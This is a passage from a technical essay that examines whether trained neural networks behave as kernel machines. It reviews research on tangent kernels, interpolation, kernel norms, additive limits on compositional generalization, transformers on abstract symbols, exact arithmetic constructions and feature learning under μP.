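The model f(x; w) = wˣ has one parameter, w, and takes a whole number x as input. It computes its output by starting with 1 and multiplying by w, x times. Training starts at w = 1, where every output is 1, and uses a single example with input 1 and answer 2. Under squared error, w moves at the rate 2 − w and converges to 2, so the trained model computes 2ˣ by doubling 1 repeatedly, and returns 1,024 at input 10.

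Domingos's integral describes this model perfectly. The gradient of the output is x wˣ⁻¹, which is 1 at the training input, so the tangent kernel between x and the training input is x wˣ⁻¹. The trained output is the initial output plus the accumulated correction:

f(x) = 1 + ∫ x wˣ⁻¹ (2 − w) dt = 1 + ∫₁² x wˣ⁻¹ dw = 2ˣ

One could say that the model has stored one example and retrieves it at input 10 with a correction of 1,023. That is accurate, but the weight on the stored example is so large because the model multiplies repeatedly, and working out the similarity means doing the same multiplications. With the kernel frozen at its initial value, which is simply x, the same example would give 1 + x, or 11 at input 10. The learned kernel and the fixed kernel agree on the training data and differ by a factor of about 93 there. (The model's form supplies the repetition in this example, and training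 supplies only the number to multiply by. A network would have to learn more of the procedure.)

A deep network's tangent kernel depends on what its earlier layers compute. The network's output is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden units, so its gradient with respect to those weights is the list of hidden values. The tangent kernel therefore includes the term h(x) · h(x′), where h(x) is the list of hidden values for input x. If the earlier layers compute parity, two rows of pixels can count as similar because both have odd parity, even if they have nothing else in common. Computing that similarity requires running the network's parity procedure on each row. Kernel machines with learned kernels can also solve modular addition.

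Machine Learning Times' *Gradient Descent Models Are Kernel Machines (Deep Learning)* notes that the theorem puts all of a deep network's nonlinearity in the kernel function. Any learned procedure would be there too. Bell and colleagues reach a similar view from experiments. In a small three-class problem, their exact kernel did not track ordinary distance between inputs, and its predictions stayed confident far from the training data. They suggest that the network mostly learns a transformation of the input space and does only a trivial calculation afterwards. The compression argument then depends on what computes that transformation.

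A trained network also computes its answers differently from the kernel formula. The network needs only its final parameters and a single pass. To evaluate their version of the formula on images of digits, Bell and colleagues saved the network's parameters at every training step and computed a gradient for each training example at each step. The formula traces how each training example contributed to an output, and it is compatible with many different computations at run time.

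None of this shows that the similarity in a given network is learned. Calder (2021), in *Gradient Kernel Regression*, trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and, after each pass through the data, fitted a separate regression using the network's current tangent kernel. The regression was already 99% accurate with the network's random initial weights, while the network itself reached that accuracy only after training. Calder suggests that the architecture alone may supply the useful similarity. His second test, on photographs of birds and cats, gave a similar result, but its random layers were added to a network already trained on millions of images, so much of the similarity came from that earlier training. Telling a 1 from a 7 is also an easy task, so a learned kernel could improve little on a fixed one.

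## Interpolation and what a kernel counts as simple

Even if premise 1 holds, the reply needs premise 2, that kernel machines are smooth predictors that work by similarity. People often shorten this to the claim that networks "only interpolate", but interpolation has two meanings. It can mean exact fit, which is zero error on every training example, or convex-hull interpolation, which is prediction at a point that is a weighted average of training inputs. In the opening example, the Gaussian kernel machine and the rule 5x + 5 both fit the training data exactly. Input 2 lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs and input 10 lies outside it, whichever predictor we use. So we can't tell from either kind of interpolation whether a predictor follows a rule.

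### Fitting the data exactly

Deep networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well, although statistics textbooks warn that a model flexible enough to fit noisy data exactly will predict badly. In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) found that kernel machines can also fit exactly and predict well. They used two synthetic datasets and six real ones: handwritten digits, house numbers, small photographs, two sets of speech recordings and newsgroup posts. Their kernels were the smooth Gaussian and the Laplacian, exp(−‖x − z‖/σ), which has a sharp peak at x = z.

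On the digits, kernel machines that fit the training data exactly had a test error of 1.24% with the Gaussian kernel and 1.57% with the Laplacian. On the photographs they got about half the answers wrong, so an exact fit doesn't guarantee good performance. Stopping the training early barely helped, lowering the Gaussian machine's error from 51.6% with an exact fit to 50.7% at best.

The results with noisy labels were more surprising. If 10% of the digit labels are random, even a perfect classifier has a 9% error rate, because one random label in ten is right by chance. After exactly fitting 15,000 images with such labels, the Laplacian machine had an error rate of 11.4%. Its error rate with clean labels was 2.4%, equivalent to about 11.2% on noisy test labels, so fitting the wrong labels barely increased its error. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image had an error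 rate of 21.2%, so kernel machines evidently do something better than look up the closest case. They still performed well above chance with 80% of the labels corrupted. Belkin and colleagues had no theory that explained these results.

Both kernel machines and networks can also memorize random labels. The Laplacian machine needed 7 passes through the digits to fit random labels and 4 to fit the true ones, while the smooth Gaussian machine needed 873 and 20. ReLU networks need about three times as many passes for random labels as for true ones. This shows that a network can act as a lookup table when there is nothing else to learn, but not that it does so when the labels have structure.

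### Test points outside the hull

The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that above about 100 dimensions, new data almost never fall inside the hull of any realistic training set.

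A new point can be in the hull only if it lies between the smallest and largest training values on every coordinate. With 1,000 training points, the chance of this on one coordinate is 999/1,001, or 99.8%. With 1,000 independent coordinates, the chance that it holds on all of them is 13.5%, and the chance of landing in the hull is lower still, because the hull is much smaller than the box defined by these ranges. For points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that the training set must contain more than about 2^(d/2)/d points, or about 11 trillion at d = 100, before new points are likely to land in the hull.

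Balestriero and colleagues argue that interpolation can require exponentially many samples even if images occupy only a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible pixel values, because the surface can curve. The number required depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the surface, which is high even for a one-dimensional curve if it winds through many dimensions.

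They found the same problem in features that a network had learned. They examined a layer of 512 features in ResNet18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. With 10 randomly chosen features, 90% of the ImageNet test images were in the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 26% were, and with 30, only 1%.

These results refute a literal version of the reply, in which networks succeed because test inputs are averages of training inputs. But they don't show that networks learn procedures, because the Gaussian kernel machine also got nearly 99% of the digits right when almost all of them were outside the hull.

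Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but thinks that Balestriero and colleagues looked in the wrong space. If two units respond most strongly at different positions along a line, their pair of activations traces a curve as an input moves between two training points on that line. The activations leave the straight segment between their values at the two training points, even though the input stays between those points.

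To recover the underlying low-dimensional structure, Bonnasse-Gahot trained networks on digits and small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 activations of the last hidden layer through a bottleneck and reconstruct them. A bottleneck of four to eight numbers preserved the original network's accuracy, and in this compressed space nearly all test points lay in the convex hull of the training points. With a bottleneck of 16 numbers, about half did, and distance to the nearest training point predicted errors more reliably than hull membership. He concludes that these networks do interpolate, in the sense that they perform well close to the training data and worse farther away.

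That is good evidence for prediction by similarity, at least for small image classifiers. But Bonnasse-Gahot measures similarity after the last hidden layer, so a procedure learned in the hidden layers, such as computing parity, could be why a new input ends up close to the training data.

### Dense sampling in place of rules

The strongest case that interpolation can replace learned rules comes from neuroscience. Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, argue that brains and artificial networks both fit enormous numbers of parameters to enormous numbers of examples, then handle each new case by local operations such as averaging over similar examples. They compare this "direct fit" to evolution, which produces well-adapted organisms without understanding the problems it solves. A direct-fit model fails outside the region its examples cover. But if the examples are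 dense and varied enough, few real cases fall outside that region, so the model rarely has to extrapolate.

Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has three hidden layers of 300 units. They trained it on 10,000 points from a noisy sine wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the true sine function did, but failed beyond it, out to ±15. They then replaced the wave beyond ±5 with an arbitrary random walk and trained the same network on 30,000 points between −15 and 15. This time it predicted new points throughout that range without needing a rule, on a task where the sine rule would have failed badly.

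Hasson and colleagues' real-world example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people. It recognizes people who were not in its training data. They attribute this to the density of that data, so that any new face lies among many known ones. They expect the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it had trained only on Western ones.

Experiments with chicks suggest that dense data may be easier to get than it seems. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared networks with chicks raised in chambers that displayed a single object rotating through 60 degrees. The chicks later recognized the object from 11 new ranges of viewpoints. Networks trained on 10,000 simulated views from the same kind of chamber developed similar skills. The chicks succeeded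 even when an unfamiliar object was closer, pixel by pixel, to what they had seen in training, so they can't have been judging similarity by raw pixels.

However, no training set could densely cover the queries that the inference network Bengio and colleagues proposed might receive. Interpolation would work there only if similar queries mostly had similar answers, under some measure of similarity that the network either starts with or learns.

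Hasson and colleagues also concede that one could describe their network as having learned the sine function within its training range. They consider this an incidental byproduct of the data and the fitting process. But the compression argument is that structured data lead a blind fitting process to produce rules. If a network computes its answers by a rule, it contains a learned procedure, whether or not the training was designed to produce one. Hasson and colleagues accept that direct-fit models fall short on some high-level cognitive tasks.

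### Beyond the training range

ReLU networks fail on the sine wave because, far enough out along any straight line from the origin, each ReLU unit stays either on or off, so the network's output is a straight line too. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. They prove it for lazy networks with one hidden layer, where the difference between the slope at distance t and its final value shrinks like 1/t. In experiments with networks of many depths, widths and learning rates, a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the predictions outside the range.

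The one-hidden-layer kernel from the section on wide networks is an example. It equals xx′/2 for two numbers of the same sign and 0 for two numbers of opposite sign. Suppose the training data are answer 5 at input 1 and answer −5 at input −1. The weights are then 10 and −10, and the kernel machine returns 5x everywhere, including 50 at input 10. So a fixed kernel can extrapolate perfectly at any distance from the training data if its shape suits the task. If both answers are 1, as they would be for the function x², the same kernel gives |x|, which is 10 at input 10 instead of 100.

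Xu and colleagues report this pattern more generally. ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions, but they extrapolated linear functions well when the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the data held one coordinate constant or allowed only negative values on some coordinates. Which functions a network extrapolates well also depends on its hidden units. A network with one hidden layer of squaring units extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but a deeper network with the same units did not.

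An ordinary ReLU network could not continue a sine wave forever, even if it computed the wave perfectly inside the training range, so the sine experiment is a poor test for learned procedures. A fairer test is the parity network that Courtois and colleagues trained on rows with 10 outline pixels, which also worked on rows with 20. It succeeded because each small step received only values like those it had handled in training, so the whole procedure could extrapolate to unusual rows without any single step having to extrapolate.

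Graph neural networks, which apply the same small network at every node of a graph, make use of this. Shortest paths can be found by repeatedly adding the length of an edge to a known distance and taking the minimum over the alternatives. If the designer builds in the minimum, the small network has to learn only the addition, which is linear. Xu and colleagues found that such networks could work on graphs with sizes, structures and edge lengths that did not appear in training. Because the architecture supplies an important part of the procedure, the result is weaker evidence that training can find a whole procedure.

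### Kernel norm and description length

Simplicity can still matter when a model fits its training data exactly, because infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset and training has to end at one of them. Belkin and colleagues distinguish regularization, which gives up some accuracy on the training data for a simpler function, from inductive bias, which selects among functions that fit equally well. An exact fit rules out regularization in this sense but not inductive bias.

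For a kernel machine, we can write the bias down. Gradient descent that starts from the zero function ends at the exact fit with the smallest kernel norm, and the square of that norm is

yᵀ K⁻¹ y

where y is the list of training answers and K is the table of similarities among the training inputs. With the earlier two-point table, [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], the labels (1, 1) cost 1.33 and the labels (1, −1) cost 4. Both have very short descriptions, but the kernel charges three times as much when similar inputs have different answers.

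Longer patterns show how far the two measures can diverge. If 100 points lie in a row and their similarity halves with each step between them, as it does for a Laplacian kernel with suitable spacing, the first label adds 1 to the squared norm. Every later label adds 1/3 if it repeats the one before and 3 if it flips.

| Labels at 100 points | Shortest description | Squared kernel norm |
|---|---|---|
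| All 1 | very short | 34 |
| Typical coin flips, 1 or −1 | about 100 bits | about 166 |
| Alternating 1 and −1 | very short | 298 |

Under this kernel, the alternating pattern is more complex than random noise, even though a one-line program can generate it. This isn't true of all kernels. Reversing the sign of the similarity whenever two points are an odd number of steps apart gives another valid kernel, under which the alternating labels have a complexity of 34 and the constant labels 298. A kernel machine that fits the data exactly still favors simple functions, but a fixed kernel determines in advance which functions count as simple. A kernel learned from the data could come to count the alternating pattern as simple.

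In high dimensions, many fixed kernels are strongly biased toward linear functions. Sahraee-Ardakan, Emami and colleagues (2022), in *Kernel Methods and Multi-layer Perceptrons Learn Linear Models in High Dimensions*, study data whose features are essentially independent, when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features. They prove that a large class of kernels, including the NTK of fully connected networks, then predicts no better than linear regression. Different inputs in such data are nearly at right angles, so their similarities are close to zero, where the kernel is nearly linear in the similarity. Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues present this result as a warning against theories that assume independent features. Kernels do better on real images, which have a lot of structure.

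A function can also predict well without having a small norm. In one of Belkin and colleagues' synthetic tasks, giving 1% of the examples random labels multiplied the norm by more than ten, while the test error stayed near the best achievable. They prove that with noisy labels and a Gaussian kernel, the norm of a function that fits the data must grow almost exponentially with the number of examples. The norm determines which function a kernel machine picks, but why that function generalizes well is a separate question.

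### Which simple functions does training favour?

Another way to measure a network's preference for simple functions is to choose its parameters at random and see how often each function comes up. The share of parameter space that produces a function is its volume. Mingard and colleagues argue that stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of training, behaves much like drawing random networks until one fits the data. If so, training favours functions with large volume. They also argue that these functions are simple, which seems to support the compression argument.

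The discussion below a forum post by interstice (2021), *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features*, separates two claims:

- A: every function with a large volume is simple.
- B: every simple function has a large volume.

Claim A is easy to prove and holds for almost any way of turning parameters into functions. At most 1,024 functions can each have a volume of 1/1,024 or more, so one can list them in order and name any of them with about 10 bits, plus a description of the network itself. A function with a large volume therefore has a short description, but a function with a short description may still have a small volume. Claim B would require a lower limit on volume, such as exp(−βC) for every function of complexity C, where β is a constant.

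According to interstice, Mingard and colleagues prove only A. Their experiments add that some simple functions have large volumes. Both findings would be compatible with a network that could learn only linear functions. Every function it learned would be simple, and any short program that computed a nonlinear function would have no volume.

B looks doubtful in a small case using the points in a row. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network have a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is a kernel closely related to the NTK. Take three neighbouring points, and suppose the similarity is 0.5 between adjacent points and 0.25 between the two end points. All three outputs have the same sign in 46% of random networks, and the signs alternate in 12%. If we ignore an overall change of sign, there are four possible patterns with an average probability of 25%, and the alternating pattern is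 the least likely.

The compression argument needs something closer to B. If a general path-finding program has negligible volume, training may settle on some other function that is also fairly simple and fits the same mazes. Someone in the discussion calls a preference with gaps of this kind a "pseudosimplicity prior", and interstice agrees that this may describe infinitely wide networks. Such networks can approximate any function on inputs of a fixed size, but they may still need far too much data to learn one that a short program computes.

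Real networks don't necessarily have the same gaps, because the infinite-width theory may describe them badly. Interstice thinks this is more likely than real networks sharing the weakness, mainly because the theory leaves out feature learning, but calls the idea that real networks might satisfy something like B mostly speculation. Even a proof of B would leave part of the compression argument open, because a table and a procedure that compute the same function share the same volume.

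## What a fixed kernel can do on tasks governed by rules

Suppose premise 1 is true in its strongest form, so that a trained network is a kernel machine whose kernel never changes. From premises 2 and 3, we would then expect it to fail on new inputs whenever the answers follow a rule instead of varying smoothly with similarity. That failure has been proved for some rules, but so has success on others, even with inputs made entirely of symbols that never appeared in training. To judge premise 3, we therefore need to know where the rule came from in the successful cases.

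### Adding up values

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, study inputs made of separate components, such as a colour and a shape. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components match. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square, and less similar to a blue square. If the input has a separate slot for each possible component, the Gaussian kernel and the kernels of very wide networks with random weights satisfy this assumption. Lippl and Stachenfeld regard this as the best case for combining familiar parts in new ways.

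Even in the best case there is a strict limit, which follows from the formula for a kernel machine. Take inputs with two components, and let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarity of inputs that share none, one or both of them. If the pair (z₁, z₂) never appeared in training, no training example shares both components with it. Every example contributes at least κ₀ times its weight, and the examples that share one component contribute an extra κ₁ − κ₀. The prediction is therefore

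f(z₁, z₂) = κ₀A + (κ₁ − κ₀)(A₁(z₁) + A₂(z₂))

where A is the sum of all the weights, A₁(z₁) is the total weight of the examples whose first component is z₁, and A₂(z₂) is the same for the second component. No term depends on both components together, so the prediction for an unseen pair always has the form f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). For a pair in the training data there is an additional term, f₁₂(z₁, z₂), which lets the machine fit any labels at all. With more than two components, the machine adds up one value for each component and one for each combination of components that occurred together in training.

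Exclusive-or (XOR) breaks this form. It returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the training data are (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0), with labels 0, 1 and 1. A purely additive model has to satisfy

f₁(0) + f₂(0) = 0, f₁(0) + f₂(1) = 1 and f₁(1) + f₂(0) = 1

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives f₁(1) + f₂(1) = 2. The rule gives 0.

Most kernels also give some weight to f₁₂, which changes the prediction. Under the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel from the section on wide networks, two inputs that share one of their two components are 60 degrees apart. Their similarity is 1/6, compared with 1/2 for identical inputs, and the machine predicts 0.86 for (1,1). If sharing one component added almost nothing to the similarity, the prediction would be close to the correct answer, 0, but only because such a machine returns almost 0 for every new pair. Changing the labels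 from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 removes this coincidence. The ReLU kernel then predicts 1.14 where the rule gives −1. No kernel predicts a negative number here if it gives inputs that share no component a similarity of 0 and inputs that share one a positive similarity.

### Which rules fit the form

A fixed kernel of this kind can generalize a rule to new combinations only if we can write the rule as a sum of the allowed terms. For yes-or-no tasks, the sum only has to fall on the correct side of a threshold. Lippl and Stachenfeld classify a range of tasks by this criterion.

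| Task | Possible on unseen combinations? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add the hidden values of two symbols | yes | the rule is a sum |
| Say which of two items ranks higher | yes | one rank minus the other |
| AND, OR | yes | a sum compared with a threshold |
| Use one feature in context 1 and another in context 2 | yes, if each context has appeared with each feature value | one value per pair of context and feature |
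| XOR | no | depends on both bits jointly |
| Multiply the hidden values of two symbols | no | a product is not a sum |
| Say whether two items belong to the same class | no | has the structure of XOR |

The same-class task is a basic piece of reasoning: if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. An additive machine can't do it. If A and B are from one class, D and E are from another, and a positive score means "same", then the scores for (A,B) and (D,E) should be positive and those for (A,E) and (D,B) should be negative. But the first two scores and the last two have the same sum, f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(B) + f₂(E), which can't be both positive and negative.

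Ranking has a similar structure, since A above B and B above C imply A above C, but an additive machine can solve it by giving each item a number. Passing a ranking test is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned a procedure.

The machine may not learn a rule even when the rule fits the form. Suppose the inputs are pairs of symbols that stand for the numbers −4 to 4, and the training data contain every pair with at least one 0. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that the machine's answer to every unseen sum is the correct answer multiplied by the same factor, which is less than 1. For the ReLU kernel above, this factor is 1/2, so the machine's answer to 3 + 4 is 3.5. If the training data contain every pair with at least one −1, 0 or 1, the factor rises to 3/4 and the answer to 5.25. This error, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak, arises because the kernel norm is smallest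 when the machine assigns part of each training answer to that pair's own term f₁₂, and new pairs have no such term.

The leak gets worse as a random ReLU network gets deeper, because its kernel gives a growing share of the weight to complete matches. In the limit of infinite depth, the kernel machine becomes a lookup table.

The hardest version of the context task leaves out of training every input whose first feature points to category 2 and whose second feature points to category 1. A machine that uses only the context gets two thirds of the remaining data right, but is wrong on every input left out. Kernel machines scored either 100% or 0% on the left-out inputs, depending on how much weight the kernel gave to pairs of components compared with single ones. Small changes in depth and the type of hidden unit could change the outcome.

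### Ordinary networks on the same tasks

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ordinary image networks on pairs of handwritten digits or pairs of small photographs. The networks included vision transformers, which are image versions of the architecture behind language models. These networks could in principle compute functions that aren't additive, but on the addition and context tasks, an additive formula predicted their answers to new combinations very well. The networks' sums were too small, and training on more combinations brought them closer to the correct values. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest one.

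This supports the reply, since it shows ordinary networks behaving much like fixed-kernel machines on new inputs. But both tasks have additive solutions, so little about them favored any other kind of solution. The networks also weren't in the lazy regime. In the digit networks, the NTK changed substantially during training, and the theory predicted the direction of the errors better than their size.

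The same-class task is more informative because it has no additive solution. Networks with one hidden layer failed on unseen pairs when their initial weights were large, which makes training lazy, but got them right when the initial weights were very small. With small initial weights, the hidden units developed identical weights for equivalent items, so the network treated A and C alike despite never having seen them together. Digit networks also improved on this task if the two digits were far enough apart in the image, but not if they overlapped. A fixed kernel therefore explains why the lazy networks failed, and a network that learns features can avoid that failure.

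### Symbols that never appeared in training

The additive theorem is even more restrictive when every component of an input is new. No training example then shares a component with the input, so the formula reduces to the constant κ₀A and every such input gets the same answer.

*When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) studies tasks that require different answers for such inputs. A template is a string with placeholders, written as Greek letters. The simplest template task has two templates, αα with label 1 and αβ with label −1, where different letters stand for different symbols. The training data might contain AA, BB, AB and BA. The network passes the test if it returns 1 for CC and −1 for CD, although C and D never appeared in training. Other templates describe short computer programs whose variable names can change, or the pattern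 puzzles in intelligence tests.

Fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer below, fail this test. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove this with a symmetry argument. Each symbol has its own input slots, and training gives the network no information that distinguishes C from D. Averaged over random starts, its output must therefore be the same for CC as for CD, so it is wrong on at least one of them. Some settings of the weights would solve the task, but training doesn't find them, even with more data. The proof doesn't assume lazy training, so it also covers fully connected networks that learn features.

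Transformers with a fixed kernel can succeed on some tasks governed by rules. Boix-Adserà and colleagues analyze a one-layer transformer in which training adjusts only the final layer and all other weights keep their random initial values. They prove that, given enough varied data, the resulting kernel machine generalizes to unseen symbols on any template task with numerical labels, as long as no string fits two templates. The error shrinks as the number of examples grows and as each symbol becomes rarer among them.

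The difference comes from attention, the part of a transformer that scores each position in a string and takes in information mainly from high-scoring positions. A transformer has many units, called heads, that do this in parallel. In a simplified version, each head scores a position by adding a random number for the symbol there to a random number for the position itself, both drawn from the same normal distribution. The head then picks the position with the higher score. If two strings have no symbols in common, their similarity is the share of heads that pick the same position in both.

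In AA, both positions get the same symbol number, so the position numbers alone determine which position a head selects. The same is true of BB, so every head selects the same position in both strings, and their similarity is 1. In BC the symbol numbers also matter, so AA and BC have a similarity of only 3/4. AB and CD, which each contain two different symbols and share none, have a similarity of 2/3.

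These three numbers are enough to solve the task. Let S be the total weight on training strings with matching symbols and D the total weight on those with different symbols. If the training data are varied enough that few strings share symbols, the predictions for new strings are

f(CC) = S + ¾D and f(CD) = ¾S + ⅔D

Setting S = 13.6 and D = −16.8 gives the required predictions of 1 and −1. Under the kernel of a fully connected network, all three similarities equal some constant c, because none of these strings share a symbol in the same position. Both predictions are then c(S + D), so they are equal for any choice of weights.

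So the transformer's kernel machine does predict by similarity, but the similarity depends on which positions within a string match each other. Under this kernel, CC is more similar to AA than to AB because CC and AA both repeat a symbol, even though they have no symbol in common. Random attention weights produce this kernel before training starts.

The guarantee has practical limits. Even simple template tasks took a surprisingly large amount of data, and training only the last layer took more data and more passes than training the whole network. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also found that large transformers fail at the very simple task of copying a symbol that did not appear in training. In the limit of large embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent symbols), the early stages of training bring no improvement on this task. Adding one trainable number to each attention head fixes the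 problem by making it easy to pass a symbol through unchanged. A similar addition that makes matching positions easier to detect cut the data needed for several template tasks by about a factor of ten.

### Binary addition from forty examples

Fully connected networks with a fixed kernel can carry out arithmetic exactly if someone prepares the task for them. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves this for infinitely wide networks with one hidden ReLU layer. Learning to add two 10-bit numbers takes 40 training examples, although there are about a million (4¹⁰) possible pairs. In general, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs.

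The training examples are not sums but the individual rules of an addition algorithm. For each bit position, three examples cover the cases where at least one of the two bits is 1:

- If the bits are 0 and 1, write 1.
- If they are 1 and 0, write 1.
- If they are both 1, write 0 and set a carry.

A fourth example says where a carry goes next. If both bits are 0, nothing needs to happen, so that case needs no example.

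The encoding keeps these rules from interfering with each other. Each case gets its own direction in the input space, orthogonal to the others, and each training input contains exactly one case. An actual addition problem contains several cases at once, one for each active part of the calculation. The NTK between the problem and a training input then takes only two values, depending on whether the problem contains that input's case. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training outputs, with positive weights for the cases that are present and zero or slightly negative weights for those that are absent.

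In binary, 3 + 1 is 11 + 01. The rightmost bits are both 1, and the next bits are 1 and 0. Two-bit numbers have eight training cases, and two of them are present here. The kernel formula gives each present case a weight of 0.564 and each absent case a weight of −0.011. The output for the first carry is 0.564. The output for the left digit is 0.564 − 0.011 = 0.553, because one absent case also outputs a 1 there. The output for the right digit is −0.023, because only two absent cases output a 1 there. Rounding positive outputs to 1 and all others to 0 gives the digits 10 and a carry.

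A second pass moves the carry to the left position. A third pass adds it to the 1 already there, which leaves 0 and a new carry. The answer is 100, which is 4 in decimal.

Back de Luca and colleagues prove that the signs are correct as long as not too many absent cases write a 1 to the same output. For addition, the limit is 4, and there is never more than 1 such case. The proof concerns the average prediction over random initializations, and any single network deviates from that average. Back de Luca and colleagues therefore train many networks independently and average their outputs before rounding. The number of networks needed grows roughly as the square of the number of bits.

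Multiplication works the same way, with more rules and many more passes. For 10-bit numbers, the construction has 210 training cases and runs for 430 steps. The most general case is the instruction "subtract and branch if negative", which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is negative. This instruction is Turing-complete, meaning that programs built from it alone can carry out any computation, given enough memory. The network learns to execute the instruction, and the user supplies the program as part of the input.

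### Who supplies the loop

In all these constructions, the network carries out one step of the algorithm, and an ordinary computer program rounds the output, encodes it again, feeds it back and repeats. Training only stored the cases. It played no part in building the loop, and the researchers chose the algorithm, divided it into steps and gave each case its own direction in the input space.

This explains how the network can add exactly without violating the additive theorem. The correct digit for two bits is their XOR, which an additive machine can't infer for an unseen pair. But the training data here contain every pair that needs an output, and the encoding turns each pair into a single component, so within one step the machine only has to add up the contributions of components it was trained on. If it had been trained on complete sums, it would have had to learn the carrying rule from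 them. Back de Luca and colleagues leave open whether a network can infer the steps from partial records of inputs and outputs. Their network also has a fixed amount of memory, so adding longer numbers requires training a new one.

In the same/different task, the architecture supplies most of the rule. Random attention weights already separate matching from non-matching strings, and training only has to find how much weight to give each kind. The data format can also supply it. If the input includes a table of which positions match, a fully connected kernel also benefits, by the criterion in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' proof.

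Premise 2 is therefore wrong if it means that kernel machines work only near their training examples in some ordinary sense. But a machine with a fixed kernel must give the same answer to any two inputs that have the same similarity to every training example, and training cannot change which inputs these are. There are also rules that a fixed kernel can learn in principle but only with too many examples to be practical, such as sparse parities (whether an odd number of a few relevant bits are 1) and, for certain kernels, modular addition.

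Premise 3 holds up better, because training did not build a new procedure inside the network in any of these successes. But the reply uses premise 3 to rule out learned search, and a search can be spread over many passes. A fixed-kernel network that executes "subtract and branch if negative" could run a search program if an outer loop kept feeding its output back to it. The whole system would then be searching, even though the network contained only a table of cases. Language models also run in an outer loop, which adds each word or word fragment they produce to the input for the next pass. Showing that a single pass contains no search would therefore not rule out search by the whole system.

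## How networks learn features, and how far they leave the kernel regime

The reply depends on real networks staying close to a fixed kernel, but even infinitely wide networks can move away from one. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) derives the wide-network limit behind the maximal update parametrization (μP). In that limit, the hidden units keep changing throughout training.

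### A wide network that learns features

Yang and Hu take a fully connected network of width n and let three things depend on n: a constant factor in front of each layer's weights, the size of the initial random weights, and the learning rate. Some choices are useless. If the learning rate is too large, the activations or the output grow without limit as the network gets wider, and if it is too small, the output never changes. Yang and Hu prove that every other choice leads either to hidden units that change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, or to a fixed kernel, but never to both. (The proof covers tanh units and a smooth version of the ReLU, and it assumes that the number of training steps doesn't grow with the width.)

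| Scaling | Size of initial output weights | Change in each hidden unit | Infinite-width limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with learning rate 1/n | 1/√n | 1/√n | fixed kernel |
| NTK | 1/√n | 1/√n | fixed kernel |
| Mean-field (one hidden layer) | 1/n | does not shrink | learned features |
| μP | 1/n | does not shrink | learned features |

How much the hidden units change in training depends on the size of the output weights. Suppose a network has two hidden layers of n units each, and only the weights between them are trained. One step changes each unit in the second hidden layer by about the learning rate times its output weight times n, where the factor n comes from summing the squares of the n activations in the first hidden layer. With standard output weights of size 1/√n, a learning rate of 1 would change each of these units by about √n and the output by about n. The learning rate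 therefore has to fall to 1/n to keep the output change from growing with n, and each unit then changes by only about 1/√n.

Yang and Hu divide the output by another √n, which reduces the output weights to 1/n. A learning rate of 1 now changes both the hidden units and the output by about 1. As n grows, the network's initial output goes to zero, because n random terms of size 1/n add up to about 1/√n. The first hidden layer would still barely change, so they also multiply the gradient of its weights by n. The result is μP, the only scaling in which every layer changes as much as it can while the activations and the output stay bounded.

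A small example shows what this does to the kernel. Suppose an infinitely wide network has one hidden layer of linear units and takes inputs with two coordinates. The training data are (1, 0) with answer 2 and (0, 1) with answer 0, so only the first coordinate matters. To compare two inputs, multiply their values at each hidden unit and average over the units. Before training, this similarity is x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′, which treats both coordinates alike. After training with very small steps, Yang and Hu's equations give

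√5 x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′

so the first coordinate counts about 2.24 times as much as the second. Each step moves a unit's weight from the first coordinate in the direction of its output weight. The output at (0, 1) is already correct, so the weights from the second coordinate never move. Under the NTK scaling, the network fits the same two examples and the similarity stays as it was.

μP lets developers reuse a small model's settings on a large one because settings such as the learning rate don't need to change with width. When Yang and Hu trained networks on small photographs, the largest usable learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n as the width n grew under the standard scaling, but stayed constant under μP. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) extends the theory to transformers and to optimizers such as Adam, and proves that μP is the only stable scaling that meets its condition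 for feature learning at large width. Yang and Hu stress that their result about the standard scaling applies to the infinite-width limit, and that finite networks with this scaling do learn features.

### Can a fixed kernel transfer what it learned?

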